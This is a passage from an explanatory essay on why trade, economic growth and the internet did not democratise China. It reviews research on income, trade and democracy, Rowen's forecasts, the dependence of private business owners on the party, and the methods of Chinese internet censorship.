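- δᵢ is the country effect, which covers everything about the country that stayed the same throughout, such as its colonial past
- uᵢₜ is the error term, which covers everything else

They first left out δ, as earlier researchers had done. Across 150 countries between 1960 and 2000, γ was 0.072, with a standard error of 0.010. The effect is statistically clear but small. If income rises by 10 per cent, the democracy score is about 0.007 higher five years later and, because scores persist, about 0.024 higher in the long run. For comparison, the gap between the United States and Colombia was 0.5. When they added δ, γ fell to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Countries that grew faster did not, on the whole, become more democratic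 than others.

This estimate alone doesn't rule out the original effect, since 0.072 lies within two standard errors of 0.010, a range from −0.06 to 0.08. But several of the other methods Acemoglu and colleagues used gave negative estimates. They also used two instrumental variables, which are outside sources of variation in income that should not affect democracy directly. One was a country's past savings rate. The other was the income of its trading partners, which is fairly close to the kind of growth that engagement was supposed to bring. They found no sign with either instrument that income raises democracy, though they admit that neither is perfect.

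"Income and Democracy" suggests that rich countries are democratic today because societies took different paths at certain turning points over the past 500 years, some towards both prosperity and democracy and others towards neither. If this is right, rapid growth in China need not have changed its politics.

*Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the 2008 paper's method was bound to produce an insignificant result, and that a small change in the estimation reveals a strong effect. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed effects discard much of the variation in income and can make measurement error worse. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, found that the effect of income differs between former colonies and other countries, so an average near zero may hide real effects.

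### Waiting for the dictator to leave

The reply that matters most for China came from the political scientist Daniel Treisman. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) used the same equation with data from 1820 onwards, and covered only countries that were not yet democracies, because a country with a perfect score cannot rise. Income still made no clear difference over one or five years, but it did over ten to twenty. In the twenty-year data, a country whose income rose to about 2.7 times its starting level could expect its democracy score to end up higher by a quarter of the scale.

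Treisman explains the delay by how dictators keep power. Reformers who reach the top tend either to democratise or to lose their position quickly, so rulers who last are rarely reformers. Growth also helps a ruler stay in power by raising household incomes and tax revenue, even as it changes society in ways that will make trouble for his successors. Spain's income per head quadrupled under Francisco Franco, who ruled from 1939 to 1975 and allowed no democracy. Within a few years of his death, Spain had some of the highest democracy ratings in the world. In Treisman's ten-year data, the long-run effect of income on democracy was 0.17 where the leader had left and an insignificant 0.05 where he had stayed.

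Treisman also lists 21 dictators under whom income passed $6,000 in 1990 dollars. Their countries became slightly less democratic while they ruled, but gained an average of 8.1 points on a 21-point democracy scale in the ten years after they left. These cases are not all independent, since Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and the Soviet Union changed in the same few years as Soviet power collapsed. Germany changed because the Allies defeated and occupied it.

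China changed leaders at about the right moment for this theory. Soon after Xi Jinping took over, Treisman wrote that China had only recently reached incomes at which continued authoritarian rule is surprising. He suggested that the smooth handover might mean the party had found a better way of picking leaders who would preserve the system, but thought it too early to say. The record since then supports that suggestion. Xi tightened control and, by removing the term limit, put off the next succession, which is when Treisman would expect another chance of reform. This outcome does not refute the theory, and neither would several more like it, because reform could always follow a later succession.

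### Henry Rowen's forecast

In the autumn of 1996, Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford University, predicted that China would become a democracy "around 2015" (quoted in Reason, 2013). His article, "The Short March: China's Road to Democracy", appeared in The National Interest.

His method was simple. Freedom House rated every country with an income of at least $8,000 per head as at least Partly Free, unless it lived off oil exports. (The figure is in 1995 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power.) Rowen projected China's growth forward, found that it would bring the country near or beyond that level by 2015, and expected China to resemble the countries already there. He set out this reasoning again in 2007, in *When will the Chinese people be free?*

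A shorter version of the forecast from the Hoover Institution, where Rowen was a fellow, uses a figure of $7,000 and takes Taiwan and South Korea as models. It puts China's freedom rating in 2015 at about the same level as Taiwan's in 1984, 33 out of 100, and predicts that it would soon rise much further. But Taiwan was still under martial law in 1984, so the method supported a forecast of some political liberalisation by 2015 and perhaps democracy later, rather than a democratic China in 2015. The article also recommends that Washington make China's trade status permanent and put no extra obstacles in the way of its WTO membership, because a richer China would become more democratic.

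Rowen revised the forecast twice. In *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (2001) he recalculated China's income and moved the date for Partly Free to 2020. In 2007 he returned to his original date of 2015 and added that China would be rated Free by 2025 if its economy and schooling kept growing as they had. All three dates have passed, and Freedom House still rates China Not Free.

The economic half of the forecast held up well. In 2001 Rowen had assumed that income per head would grow by 4.5 per cent a year, but *China is Moving Towards Democracy* (2010), a reprint of his 2007 article, puts the average over the previous decade at 8.5 per cent. Treisman puts China's income per head in 2016 at just under $15,000 at most, in 2011 dollars. Rowen's threshold of $8,000 in 1995 dollars is about $12,000 in 2011 dollars, because American prices rose by nearly half between those years. The comparison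 is rough, but China seems to have reached the threshold, or come close to it, at about the time he expected.

Rowen mistook the income at which existing democracies become stable for one at which dictatorships become democracies. In the Hoover version, he chose $7,000 because democracy had become stable everywhere at that level, and in 2001 he cited the work of Przeworski and his colleagues, who found existing democracies "impregnable" at about $8,000. But Przeworski and Limongi had found no income at which a dictatorship could be counted on to fall. In 1985 dollars, Portugal's fell at about $4,700, while Singapore's was still in place at $11,700.

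Rowen also cited the fact that, in 1998, Freedom House rated all 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 at least Partly Free. But few of them had reached that income under one-party rule, and Singapore, the Asian country that came closest to doing so, was still only Partly Free. China was therefore joining a group of countries that mostly had a different history from its own, and fixed effects remove differences of this kind.

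Rowen considered the objection that the party would keep its legitimacy for as long as it raised incomes. He answered in 2007 that the party had to choose between keeping control, at the risk of stagnation, and loosening it, at the risk of eventually losing power. He took the village elections, the bolder newspapers and the new legal institutions as signs that it was loosening control. The Centre for Independent Studies (2008), an Australian research organisation, argued instead that reform and growth had strengthened the party's hold on power, making it the "agent and beneficiary" of change. Treisman's finding that growth helps rulers stay in office supports the Centre's view, at least in the short run.

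Others shared Rowen's optimism. According to Asian Century Institute's *China's democratic future??* (2014), the political scientist Minxin Pei placed China, at about $9,000 per head, well inside a "zone of democratic transition". Rowen told a journalist in 2013 that he still expected change, and stressed that people become more willing to voice their views as they become better educated. In another essay, Rowen recalled that Deng Xiaoping had told George Shultz, the American secretary of state, in 1988 that China would be a democracy in fifty years, and he wondered whether Deng had meant "Forget about it."

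### What the middle class wanted

Higher incomes can bring democracy only if people want political change enough to take risks for it. Rowen looked for signs of this in opinion surveys. In a 2005 survey of twenty countries, China had the largest share of people who agreed that the free market was the best economic system, at 74 per cent. But Rowen also reported that Chinese people had high confidence in their government and seemed satisfied with how "democracy" was developing. Both results make sense if people liked markets and credited the party with introducing them.

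In *A Middle Class Without Democracy* (2013), the political scientist Jie Chen argues from surveys in Chinese cities that middle-class people care about their individual rights but have little enthusiasm for competition between parties, partly because so many of them depend on the state. Modernisation theorists usually assume a middle class that earns its living independently of the government. In China, many of the best-educated people work in government offices, state companies, public hospitals and universities. Clinton saw that state employment gave the party power over factory workers, but it also gives the party power over the professionals who, according to the theory, should lead the demand for change.

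People with private incomes may also be cautious. In a large and unequal country, a prosperous minority can fear what a poorer majority would vote for. Treisman points out that democracies often do not redistribute more than dictatorships, and that authoritarian governments have seized and reallocated land more often. But a family that has recently bought its first flat may not want to test this. (Business owners had further reasons to stay close to officials.)

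Education did not work quite as the theory assumes either. Rowen expected a great deal from it, and China tripled yearly university admissions to five million between 1999 and 2005. But what students learn depends on what the government has them taught. Treisman cites research by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, who found that a new school curriculum in the 2000s made Chinese students more sceptical of "unconstrained democracy". This is compatible with the more liberal attitudes in the surveys Johnston cites, since a graduate may be more liberal than her parents and still doubt that competitive elections would suit China.

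Survey respondents cannot be sure who will see their answers, and some will overstate their support for the government, so high approval figures alone mean little. Comparing groups helps only if everyone exaggerates to the same degree. State employees may have more to lose from a critical answer, so part of the gap between them and other people may reflect caution rather than loyalty. Censorship also affects sincere answers, because people may know little about the alternatives. When the government calls its own system a democracy, a person who says she is satisfied with democracy may mean only that she is satisfied with the government.

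Whether people were content or afraid made little difference to Clinton's prediction at first, since neither group would openly demand a greater say, but it could matter a great deal later. Treisman notes that citizens will revolt only if they believe many others will join them. A middle class that is silent out of fear could therefore change its behaviour quickly if that belief changed, while a contented one would have no reason to.

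### Taiwan and South Korea

In 1994 Clinton had named Taiwan and South Korea as places where contact and growth had worked, and Rowen built his forecast on them. Both became rich under dictatorships and then democratised. In Przeworski and Limongi's figures, in 1985 dollars, South Korea's income per head rose from $911 in 1961 to $5,080 in 1987, the last year they count it as a dictatorship. Taiwan's had reached $8,067 by 1990, and it held its first direct presidential election in 1996. American prices roughly doubled between 1985 and 2011, so in the 2011 dollars Treisman uses for China, South Korea's 1987 income would be about $10,000 and Taiwan's 1990 income about $16,000. China's income per head was probably in that range by 2016, so poverty alone does not explain why China did not democratise as Taiwan and South Korea did.

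Even in Taiwan, growth may have contributed less to democracy than it seems. Przeworski and Limongi point out that if the Taiwanese dictatorship had a 2 per cent chance each year of ending for reasons unrelated to development, it would have had about an even chance of ending by 1995 without any growth. They think it most likely ended for geopolitical reasons. Treisman gives growth more credit, and notes that Taiwan and South Korea both liberalised within ten years of a change of leader, under Chiang Ching-kuo and Chun Doo-hwan.

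Politicians outside the ruling party had more to build on in Taiwan and South Korea than in China. When Taiwan was about as poor as China was in the mid-1990s, it already held local elections in which people outside the ruling Kuomintang took part, and competition gradually moved up to the national level. South Korea held elections under Park Chung Hee in the 1960s and 1970s, although the ruling party determined the outcome. China's village elections never grew into contests for real government office, and the Communist Party allowed no opposition to organise.

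Both governments also depended on the United States for their defence, so their leaders had reason to care what Washington thought of them, especially in Taiwan after the United States moved its recognition to Beijing in 1979. China had its own nuclear weapons and did not need a protector. It mainly wanted trade from Washington, and in 1994 the United States stopped using trade as leverage over human rights.

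A ruling party's prospects in a free election may matter as much. In March 1996 Beijing tried to frighten Taiwan's voters away from President Lee Teng-hui, the Kuomintang's candidate, but Lee won with 54 per cent of the vote, as the Wilson Quarterly recounts. In South Korea, Chun's chosen successor won the 1987 presidential election against a divided opposition. In both places, people who had governed under dictatorship kept the presidency after the first free vote. A party also need not have liberal origins to give up its monopoly, as the Kuomintang did, since Soviet advisers had helped to organise it in the 1920s.

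Two successes are not enough to show which of these conditions mattered most, and Rowen picked his models from countries that had democratised. Treisman points to Singapore, which did not liberalise after Lee Kuan Yew handed over to a new prime minister in 1990, when income was about $14,000 per head. Timing may also have mattered. Taiwan and South Korea began to open politically in 1986 and 1987, before the Soviet Union collapsed. By the time China reached similar incomes, its leaders had spent more than twenty years studying how the Soviet party had tried reform and lost power.

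## Why private business, foreign firms and trade rules did not weaken the party

Clinton expected rising incomes to loosen the party's control, but he also expected foreign competition and WTO rules to loosen it directly. If trade has this direct effect, countries that trade more should become more democratic even when their incomes are no higher. Several economists have found this pattern on average, but it differs between countries in a way that matters a great deal for China.

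### What trade does on average

Countries that trade a lot are more often democratic, but this may be because democracies open their markets. To find out whether trade also makes countries democratic, economists use an instrumental variable, in this case something that changes how much a country trades but has no other connection with its politics. Distance is a common choice, since a country far from the world's large markets trades less whoever governs it. Researchers estimate how much distance reduces trade and how much it reduces democracy, and then divide:

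effect of trade on democracy = effect of distance on democracy ÷ effect of distance on trade

If doubling the distance cut trade by 20 per cent and lowered a democracy score by 2 points, the estimated effect would be 1 point for each 10 per cent of trade. This estimate is valid only if distance affects democracy through trade alone. That is hard to be sure of, because remote countries also have different neighbours and fewer foreign visitors.

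López-Córdova and Meissner (2008), in *The Impact of International Trade on Democracy*, predicted each country's trade from its size and location, using three samples from the previous 130 years. They found that trade promoted democracy in the long run. For the period after 1960, they estimated that a rise in trade of one standard deviation, a typical gap between countries, could eventually make Indonesia, Russia or Venezuela as democratic as the United States, Britain or France. Russia and Venezuela are awkward examples of such an enormous effect because they mainly export oil and gas. In the working paper behind the article, *The Globalization of Trade and Democracy, 1870-2000* (2005), López-Córdova and Meissner noted that countries did not seem to become more democratic by exporting more oil or other commodities.

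They also found that trade seemed to promote democracy only where workers had enough capital, such as machinery and buildings. They took this as a sign that trade has this effect when it enriches the middle class. China had little capital per worker when it joined the WTO, so even someone who accepted this result should have expected democracy to take time.

According to Eichengreen and Leblang (2006), in *Democracy and Globalization*, that research covered 115 countries. Their own, larger sample grew from 14 countries in 1870 to 156 by 1998. As an instrument for trade, they used a country's average distance from the rest of the world, weighted towards the biggest traders. Across 6,837 yearly observations, with income per head held constant, the coefficient on the logarithm of trade as a share of national income was 0.174, with a standard error of 0.059. If the coefficient were a probability,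 a country that doubled its trade share would be about 12 percentage points more likely to be a democracy, though they warn that their method does not strictly allow that reading. In the same equation, the coefficient on legal systems of socialist origin, such as China's, was −0.466. On these figures, a country would have to multiply its trade share by nearly fifteen to offset that.

When Eichengreen and Leblang examined how countries changed from one year to the next, they found much less support for engagement. Democracies that traded more were more likely to remain democracies, but dictatorships that traded more were also slightly more likely to remain dictatorships. Przeworski and Limongi had similarly found that higher income protected democracies far more reliably than it created them. The result for dictatorships is no longer statistically significant once the equation also includes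 capital controls, so it is weak evidence that trade keeps autocrats in power and does not support the claim that trade removes them. Eichengreen and Leblang cite China as a case where opening the economy has "not obviously undermined autocratic control."

The best evidence for Clinton's side came later, from *Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy* (Tabellini and Magistretti 2023), which separates trade with democracies from trade with autocracies. Its instrument uses the spread of jet aircraft, which made air freight much cheaper after the mid-1960s, while the cost of sea freight fell far less. Cheaper air freight made trade easier between Japan and France, because the sea route between them is much longer than the flight, but made little difference between Japan and China. Since air freight's advantage grew over time, Tabellini and Magistretti could compare each country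 with its own past.

Tabellini and Magistretti studied 116 countries between 1960 and 2015 and found that an 80 per cent increase in trade with democracies over five years raised a country's democracy score by about 4 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Trade with autocracies had no clear effect. In surveys of about 224,000 people in 74 countries, those whose country traded more with democracies when they were aged 16 to 24 later viewed democracy more favourably. Only imports had this effect, and the researchers found no sign that it worked by strengthening the middle class. They think that people in autocracies take good products from democracies as a sign that democracy works, especially when those democracies are growing quickly and are culturally close to them. China's boom depended heavily on exports, and many of the democracies that bought them grew slowly after 2008.

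China's score on that scale was −7 when it joined the WTO. A gain of 4 points would have raised it to −3, still below the threshold of zero that Tabellini and Magistretti use to separate autocracies from democracies.

There is a more basic reason not to apply the estimate to China. An instrumental variable measures the effect of trade only in countries whose trade the instrument changed, and cheaper air freight predicts little extra trade between China and democracies. China traded heavily with them because its leaders decided to open the economy. The method excludes trade that governments choose because it could not otherwise separate cause from effect. But a government that chooses when and how to open can prepare for the political consequences, as the party had been doing since the early 1990s. A small country connected to Europe by cheap flights has much less chance to do so. The average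 effect may therefore be real but a poor guide to a large one-party state.

### Owners who needed officials

Clinton was right that people would leave the state sector. Private business had once been illegal in China, but *Capitalism without democracy* (Tsai, 2007) reports that it had grown to 30 million firms, which employed more than 200 million people and produced half of national output. A review from the Independent Institute concludes that the party lost some of its power over ordinary lives as a result, but that its political power remained "largely intact."

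Clinton had not considered how much the owners of these firms would need the state. The state owns urban land and most large banks, so a manufacturer who wants a site or a loan must usually deal with officials. Property rights were also unclear, especially in the early years, when many owners registered their firms as collectives to protect themselves. This practice, known as "wearing a red hat", worked only as long as local officials cooperated. An owner who quarrelled with them over politics could lose the business.

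Kellee Tsai, a political scientist who surveyed private owners across the country and interviewed hundreds of people, found that the owners were not agitating for democracy. Some had supported the students in 1989, but by the 2000s most were working eighteen-hour days to stay in business, and others were saving for a child's education or planning to emigrate. "Most entrepreneurs feel that the system generally works for them," she writes. They still changed the system by working out informal arrangements with local officials, after which national leaders reformed the formal rules in ways that gave private firms more legitimacy and security. Tsai thinks this may have achieved more than protest or voting would have. The changes made business more secure but gave nobody else a right to speak or organise.

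The party also admitted private business owners as members. It had banned their recruitment in 1989, but many local officials ignored the ban during the 1990s, and in 2002 the party changed its constitution to let them join. According to Bruce Dickson's *Wealth into Power* (2008), the party needed private firms to provide growth and jobs, and it wanted to stop their owners from becoming an organised opposition.

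The party recruited some business owners, but most of the "red capitalists", Dickson's term for business owners in the party, had joined before they went into business. They used their political connections to get rich. At least a quarter of private firms had once belonged to state enterprises. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch for Wealth into Power* reports that officials and their relatives were moving into business faster than the party was recruiting existing owners. Many people therefore kept their party connections when they left the state sector.

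Theories that capitalists will demand democracy often draw on European history. The sociologist Barrington Moore summed up his as "no bourgeois, no democracy". He argued that early capitalists fought monarchs and landed aristocrats for influence, and that parliaments came out of that struggle. Dickson points out that China's capitalists had no such enemy. The party had destroyed the landlords as a class in the 1950s, and it created the new capitalist class when it began economic reform. He regards private owners as one of the party's most important bases of support. *Disincentives for Democratic Change in China*, a working paper from the East-West Center in Hawaii, makes a similar argument about most groups in China's cities.

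It is hard to tell how much of this support comes from conviction rather than dependence. Sun Dawu, who ran a large farming business in the northern province of Hebei, openly sympathised with rights lawyers, and in 2021 a court sentenced him to eighteen years in prison. Even an owner with good connections has little protection. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba and a party member, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped the stock-market listing of his finance company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Dickson had described the relationship between party and business as stable and good for both sides. It has proved stable, but it is unequal, because the party can end the benefits for any owner and no single owner has that power over the party.

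### Party branches and foreign investors

As workers moved into private companies, the party organised there too. Its constitution requires a branch in any workplace with three or more party members, and Chinese company law requires firms, including foreign-owned ones, to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. Dickson found that the party encouraged private businesses to form these branches. Some owners complained when the party interfered too much, because they cared mainly about growth.

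A party branch in a private company does not usually run the business, and in many firms it probably does little more than recruit members and hold study sessions. It gives the party much less control than the old state workplace did. But through the branch, the party still has members and a source of information inside the workforce, which independent trade unions may not organise because the party allows only its own union federation.

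The political scientist Mary Gallagher has argued that foreign investment helped China's leaders delay political change because it arrived before they had privatised much of the state sector. Foreign companies brought capital, technology and jobs, so the government did not have to hand its largest firms to Chinese owners who might have become a rival centre of power. The new factories also let officials try out a labour market without lifetime employment. When state firms later laid off workers, officials could say the layoffs were necessary for China to survive foreign competition.

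Gallagher argues that competition from foreign firms made dangerous reforms safer for the party, whereas Clinton had expected it to weaken the party. Foreign investors had little reason to support Chinese dissidents, since they risked losing their licences and had nothing to gain from a change of government. Some defended China's interests abroad, as in 1994, when American companies pressed Clinton not to endanger their trade with China.

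### Courts for trade disputes

WTO membership changed Chinese law. By its own count, the central government reviewed some 2,300 laws, regulations and departmental rules to bring them into line with its commitments, and it began to publish trade rules that officials had kept to themselves. Barshefsky had named no provision that would extend the rule of law from trade to politics, but the terms of accession did include one on judicial review, in which China promised to maintain tribunals, independent of the officials concerned, where companies could challenge administrative decisions about trade.

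That promise covers a customs ruling or a refused import licence, but not an arrest, a closed newspaper or a banned association. Chinese citizens had been able to sue government agencies since 1990, before WTO entry, but the law did not let them sue the party, which directs those agencies. Party committees also oversee the courts and choose their leading judges. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, the president of the Supreme People's Court, told legal officials to resist judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

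Commercial courts could still improve under these conditions. China opened specialist courts for intellectual property in 2014, and a party that wants investment has good reasons to let judges decide patent cases fairly. Supporters of engagement hoped that judges and citizens would get used to impartial rulings and come to expect them in other kinds of cases. The rights lawyers whom the police detained in 2015 had tried to bring this about. But the WTO agreements did not protect them, because only governments can bring cases at the WTO, and only about trade.

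A dispute over books and films shows how narrow the WTO's authority was. In 2007 the United States complained that China let only state-owned companies import foreign publications, films and music. China said it relied on these companies to check the content. The United States won in 2009, but it had not challenged censorship itself. The WTO's judges held that China could protect public morals with less restriction on trade by having government officials do all the checking. The ruling required China to let more companies import, but still allowed it to censor what they brought in.

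### Whether China ever opened enough

Defenders of the theory can reply that China never fully applied it. The state kept control of the largest banks, energy, telecommunications and much heavy industry, and kept ownership of the land. The economist Nicholas Lardy, who has credited private firms with most of China's growth since 1978, argues that market reform stalled under Xi and that bank lending shifted back towards state firms. If political change depends on business owners who do not need the government, China may have had too few of them.

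This is a fair explanation of why private owners stayed so cautious. Officials would have had less power over them if banks had lent on purely commercial terms and owners had held secure title to land. But the explanation is much less convincing as a defence of the policy, because American leaders were predicting the effects of the agreement they had negotiated, which left the banks and the land in the state's hands. The party kept these sectors partly because they gave it political control, so it was never likely to give them up for lower tariffs.

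The reply also makes the theory difficult to test. China cut its tariffs and let private firms grow to half of the economy, which is a large reform by any ordinary standard. If only complete marketisation counts, a ruling party can always prevent a test of the theory by keeping a few important industries. Going further might not have been enough either. Singapore has had very open trade and reliable commercial courts for decades, and the same party has governed it since 1959, although the Singaporean state owns large companies too.

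### When exports slowed

Trade might also have weakened the party by making it depend on foreign customers. If exports fell, workers would lose their jobs and might turn against the government. China's exports grew by about 18 per cent a year between 1992 and 2008, but manufacturing exports grew by only 3.6 per cent a year between 2013 and 2015. In the spring of 2015, several hundred workers marched through Dongguan, a manufacturing centre in Guangdong, after their clothing factory shut overnight and its manager disappeared.

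Campante, Chor and Li (2019), in *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown*, compared prefectures, the level of government below the province. Prefectures export different products, so a fall in world demand for shoes hurts some more than others, whatever their officials do. The researchers combined each prefecture's original mix of exports with later changes in world trade in each product to construct an instrumental variable for the loss of exports. They took their strike data from China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights organisation, because the government published no such figures.

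*How China's Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, gives the results of the final version, published in 2023. A loss of about $841 in exports per worker, one standard deviation, raised the number of strikes by 16 per cent of the level in a typical prefecture. The estimate in the 2019 draft, which used fewer years, was 28 per cent. The data leave out strikes that nobody outside heard about, so the true effect is larger if officials suppressed news most where trouble was worst.

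The same loss of exports led local governments to raise spending on public security by 2 per cent and social spending by 1.7 per cent. Local leaders also put more emphasis on "maintaining social stability" in their yearly reports. Younger party secretaries, who still hoped for promotion, did more than those close to retirement. In the draft, richer prefectures relied more on social spending and less on the police. Qiu (2026) found in *Building Jobs* that cities hit by the slowdown lost factory jobs and then gained construction jobs, especially where unrest had grown and leaders had stronger career incentives.

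The central government held local leaders responsible. A prefecture's party secretary had on average a 16.3 per cent chance of a sideways transfer, which tends to harm a career. The same loss of exports raised that chance by 7.6 percentage points. Beijing was more likely to move secretaries whose prefectures had more strikes than others with similar losses, which suggests that it tried to separate bad management from bad luck. In the draft, Campante and colleagues note that voters in democracies, by contrast, often punish politicians for economic shocks they could not control.

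These officials had to answer for unrest to their superiors, who wanted it to stop. Clinton had hoped they would have to answer to the people with grievances. The slowdown was also a fairly mild test, because exports mostly kept growing, though more slowly. Workers struck mainly over layoffs and unpaid wages, which a local government can often settle with money, and they had no independent unions to link strikes across cities.

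## How China censored an internet that was expected to be uncontrollable

Many of the workers who went on strike in 2015 had smartphones. Clinton had expected the internet to help people like them, and compared the Chinese government's efforts to control it to trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. China now has more than a billion internet users, and its government largely decides what they can easily read and publish. Some banned information still gets through every day, but it usually reaches only a small part of the population.

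### Why people expected censorship to fail

In June 1989, less than two weeks after the killings around Tiananmen Square, former US president Ronald Reagan told an audience in London that totalitarianism would be "brought down by the David of the microchip." According to Learning on Screen's summary, *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London* (1989), he also said that new communications technology had started an unstoppable march towards democracy in the communist world. Most of Eastern Europe's communist governments fell within months, and many people concluded that he was right.

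The internet seemed even harder to control than television or fax machines. It splits messages into packets that can take different routes, so they can go around a failed link. In 1993 John Gilmore, an American programmer and activist, said that the network treats censorship as damage and routes around it. Anyone with a connection could publish, which would produce far more text than censors could read, and encryption could hide the contents of messages. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow told governments that the online world was naturally independent of them.

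There was also a political argument that a government that wanted economic growth would need the internet for business, and that foreign news and ideas would come in with the trade. Citizens would then see how people lived elsewhere and expect more from their own rulers. The journalist Robert Wright predicted that resisting the internet's political logic would "plainly be futile within a decade or two."

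Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, were among the early dissenters. In *The Internet and State Control in Authoritarian Regimes* (2001), they found little evidence for the optimism about the internet. One study of 144 countries had shown that better-connected countries were freer, but its latest data came from 1993, when few people in poor countries were online. Freer countries might also have adopted the internet sooner, rather than becoming freer because of it.

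They pointed out that authoritarian governments often control the internet from its beginnings and shape how it grows. In China the state had built most of the network, and from 1996 a government committee decided who could run the few main networks that connected the others. The authorities were already blocking foreign news sites, and website owners employed censors, known as "Big Mamas", to moderate chat rooms. When an explosion destroyed a school in Jiangxi province in March 2001, these censors immediately deleted comments they thought too critical. The state also publicised the trials of a few offenders, such as Lin Hai, who had sent a list of e-mail addresses to a pro-democracy magazine.

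Kalathil and Boas predicted only that such controls could last for the short to medium term. China officially had 22.5 million internet users at the end of 2000, and nobody knew whether the same methods would work on forty times as many. In their later book, *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, Kalathil and Boas identified a mistaken assumption that has held up worse than most of the forecasts. Optimists had assumed that the internet would stay as hard to control as it was in its early years, even in countries where governments were building it.

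### From the border to the platform

Traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through a small number of gateways run by state-owned companies. Equipment there checks the traffic against lists of banned sites and terms. Foreigners call this system the Great Firewall. When someone in China tries to open a banned site, the system can return a false address, discard the data or cut the connection. It can also slow a site down until people stop using it. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, report that between 2015 and 2017 the firewall blocked 12 of the world's 100 most visited websites, including Google, Facebook and YouTube, and 9 of the top 20 news sites.

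People can get past the censorship with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends encrypted traffic to a computer outside China that then fetches the banned page. At the time of Chen and Yang's research, a VPN cost between nothing and $25 a month, and about 3 per cent of China's internet users regularly paid for one. The government could have disrupted these services much more than it did. It shut off some of the cheaper ones during politically sensitive periods, such as the national legislature's yearly meeting in March, but left most of them alone for the rest of the year, presumably because companies needed them.

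The Great Firewall also protected Chinese internet companies from their largest foreign competitors. In 2017 the ten most visited websites in China were all Chinese, while only four of the top ten in Hong Kong were local. This makes censorship easier because the government can fine or close a Chinese company but can only block a foreign one.

Since 2000, national regulations have made Chinese platforms responsible for what their users publish. A platform must delete banned material, keep a record of it and report it to the authorities. The banned categories include harming the nation's honour and disturbing social order, which are vague enough that a cautious company will delete more than officials would ask for. The company also pays for this work. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that individual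 sites employed up to 1,000 censors each, in addition to an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 government internet police and monitors.

Platforms must also verify who their users are. Beijing and other cities began requiring this of microblogs (services for short public posts) around 2012, and the Cybersecurity Law extended the requirement nationwide in 2017. Users can post under an invented name, but they normally have to register with a phone number, which is tied to their identity card. In July 2025 the government introduced an officially voluntary national online identity, which lets people prove who they are without giving the platform their details, although the police, who help to run the system, still have them.

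When somebody writes a post, software first looks for banned words. Users found ways around this early on. They wrote "river crab", for instance, because in Chinese it sounds like "harmony", the government's word for the social order that censorship was supposed to protect. In the early 2010s human censors then read what the software had missed, and deleted most of what they objected to within 24 hours. Platforms have since automated much more of the reading. (Chatbots need other methods, because they write new answers instead of hosting other people's posts.)

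The Chinese government also posts material of its own, as well as removing other people's. People in China call its hidden commentators the "50-cent party", after the fee they supposedly earn for each post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) estimates that these commentators write about 448 million comments a year. The evidence came from leaked e-mails between local offices and the propaganda department of one county in south-eastern China, which contained nearly 44,000 posts from 2013 and 2014 (Harvard Magazine, *Fake social media posts aim to distract*). Most of the commentators were government employees, and the researchers found no sign that they were paid extra.

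These commentators rarely argued with critics of the government and mostly changed the subject instead. The national total is uncertain because it is based on one county, but the leaked posts are good evidence of the tactic.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who worked on these studies, divides censorship into three methods, which she calls fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people for publishing or reading something. It works only if people know about the threat, and no government can prosecute hundreds of millions of users. The authorities therefore aim it mainly at journalists, activists and people with large audiences. In 2013, for example, China's highest court ruled that a defamatory post with 500 shares or 5,000 views could lead to a prison sentence.

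Friction makes information slower, harder or more expensive to get. A VPN subscription is friction, and so is a deleted post or a search that leaves out certain results. People may not notice it. After a dispute with Google in 2010, the Chinese government slowed the company's services for several years before blocking them completely in 2014, and many users must have thought that Google was unreliable.

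Flooding means publishing so much other material that people are less likely to come across the unwanted kind. The 50-cent party does this, and so do news outlets that all run the same official story.

Roberts told Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that friction and flooding work because most internet users are impatient. Small differences in convenience can have a large effect on what they read. If only 3 people in 100 will pay for a VPN, a blocked foreign newspaper loses most of its Chinese readers without the police threatening any of them. The government can then reserve fear for the few who go to more trouble, and avoid the resentment that threatening everyone would cause. The optimists of the 1990s were probably right that no government could make information impossible to get on a network its economy depended on, but they wrongly assumed that censorship required this.

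### What the censors deleted

The government does not publish its reasons for deleting posts. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts tried to infer these reasons by copying posts before the censors reached them, then checking repeatedly whether the posts were still online. During the first half of 2011 they collected nearly 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, covering 85 topics that ranged from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. They analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

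Censors removed about 13 per cent of all posts. Deletion rates varied less by topic than King and colleagues had expected. Censors deleted 24 per cent of posts on the topics rated most sensitive and 16 per cent of those on the least sensitive.

Discussion of a topic usually came in bursts, each set off by some event. The researchers found 87 bursts, and for each of them they calculated:

censorship magnitude = percentage of posts deleted during the burst − percentage deleted at other times

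A positive number means the censors worked harder than usual on that event. The average was 27 percentage points for events with "collective action potential", which meant protests, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist anger of a kind that had drawn crowds. It was −1 for announcements of government policy and −4 for other news. The censors also heavily deleted pornography and criticism of themselves.

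During the bursts of posts about collective action, censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation led people in Zhejiang province to rush to buy salt. The rumour had nothing to do with the party, but censors removed it, more often from local websites than from national ones. On one local site, they also deleted every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had founded an organisation with more than 400 members, even though the central government backed him.

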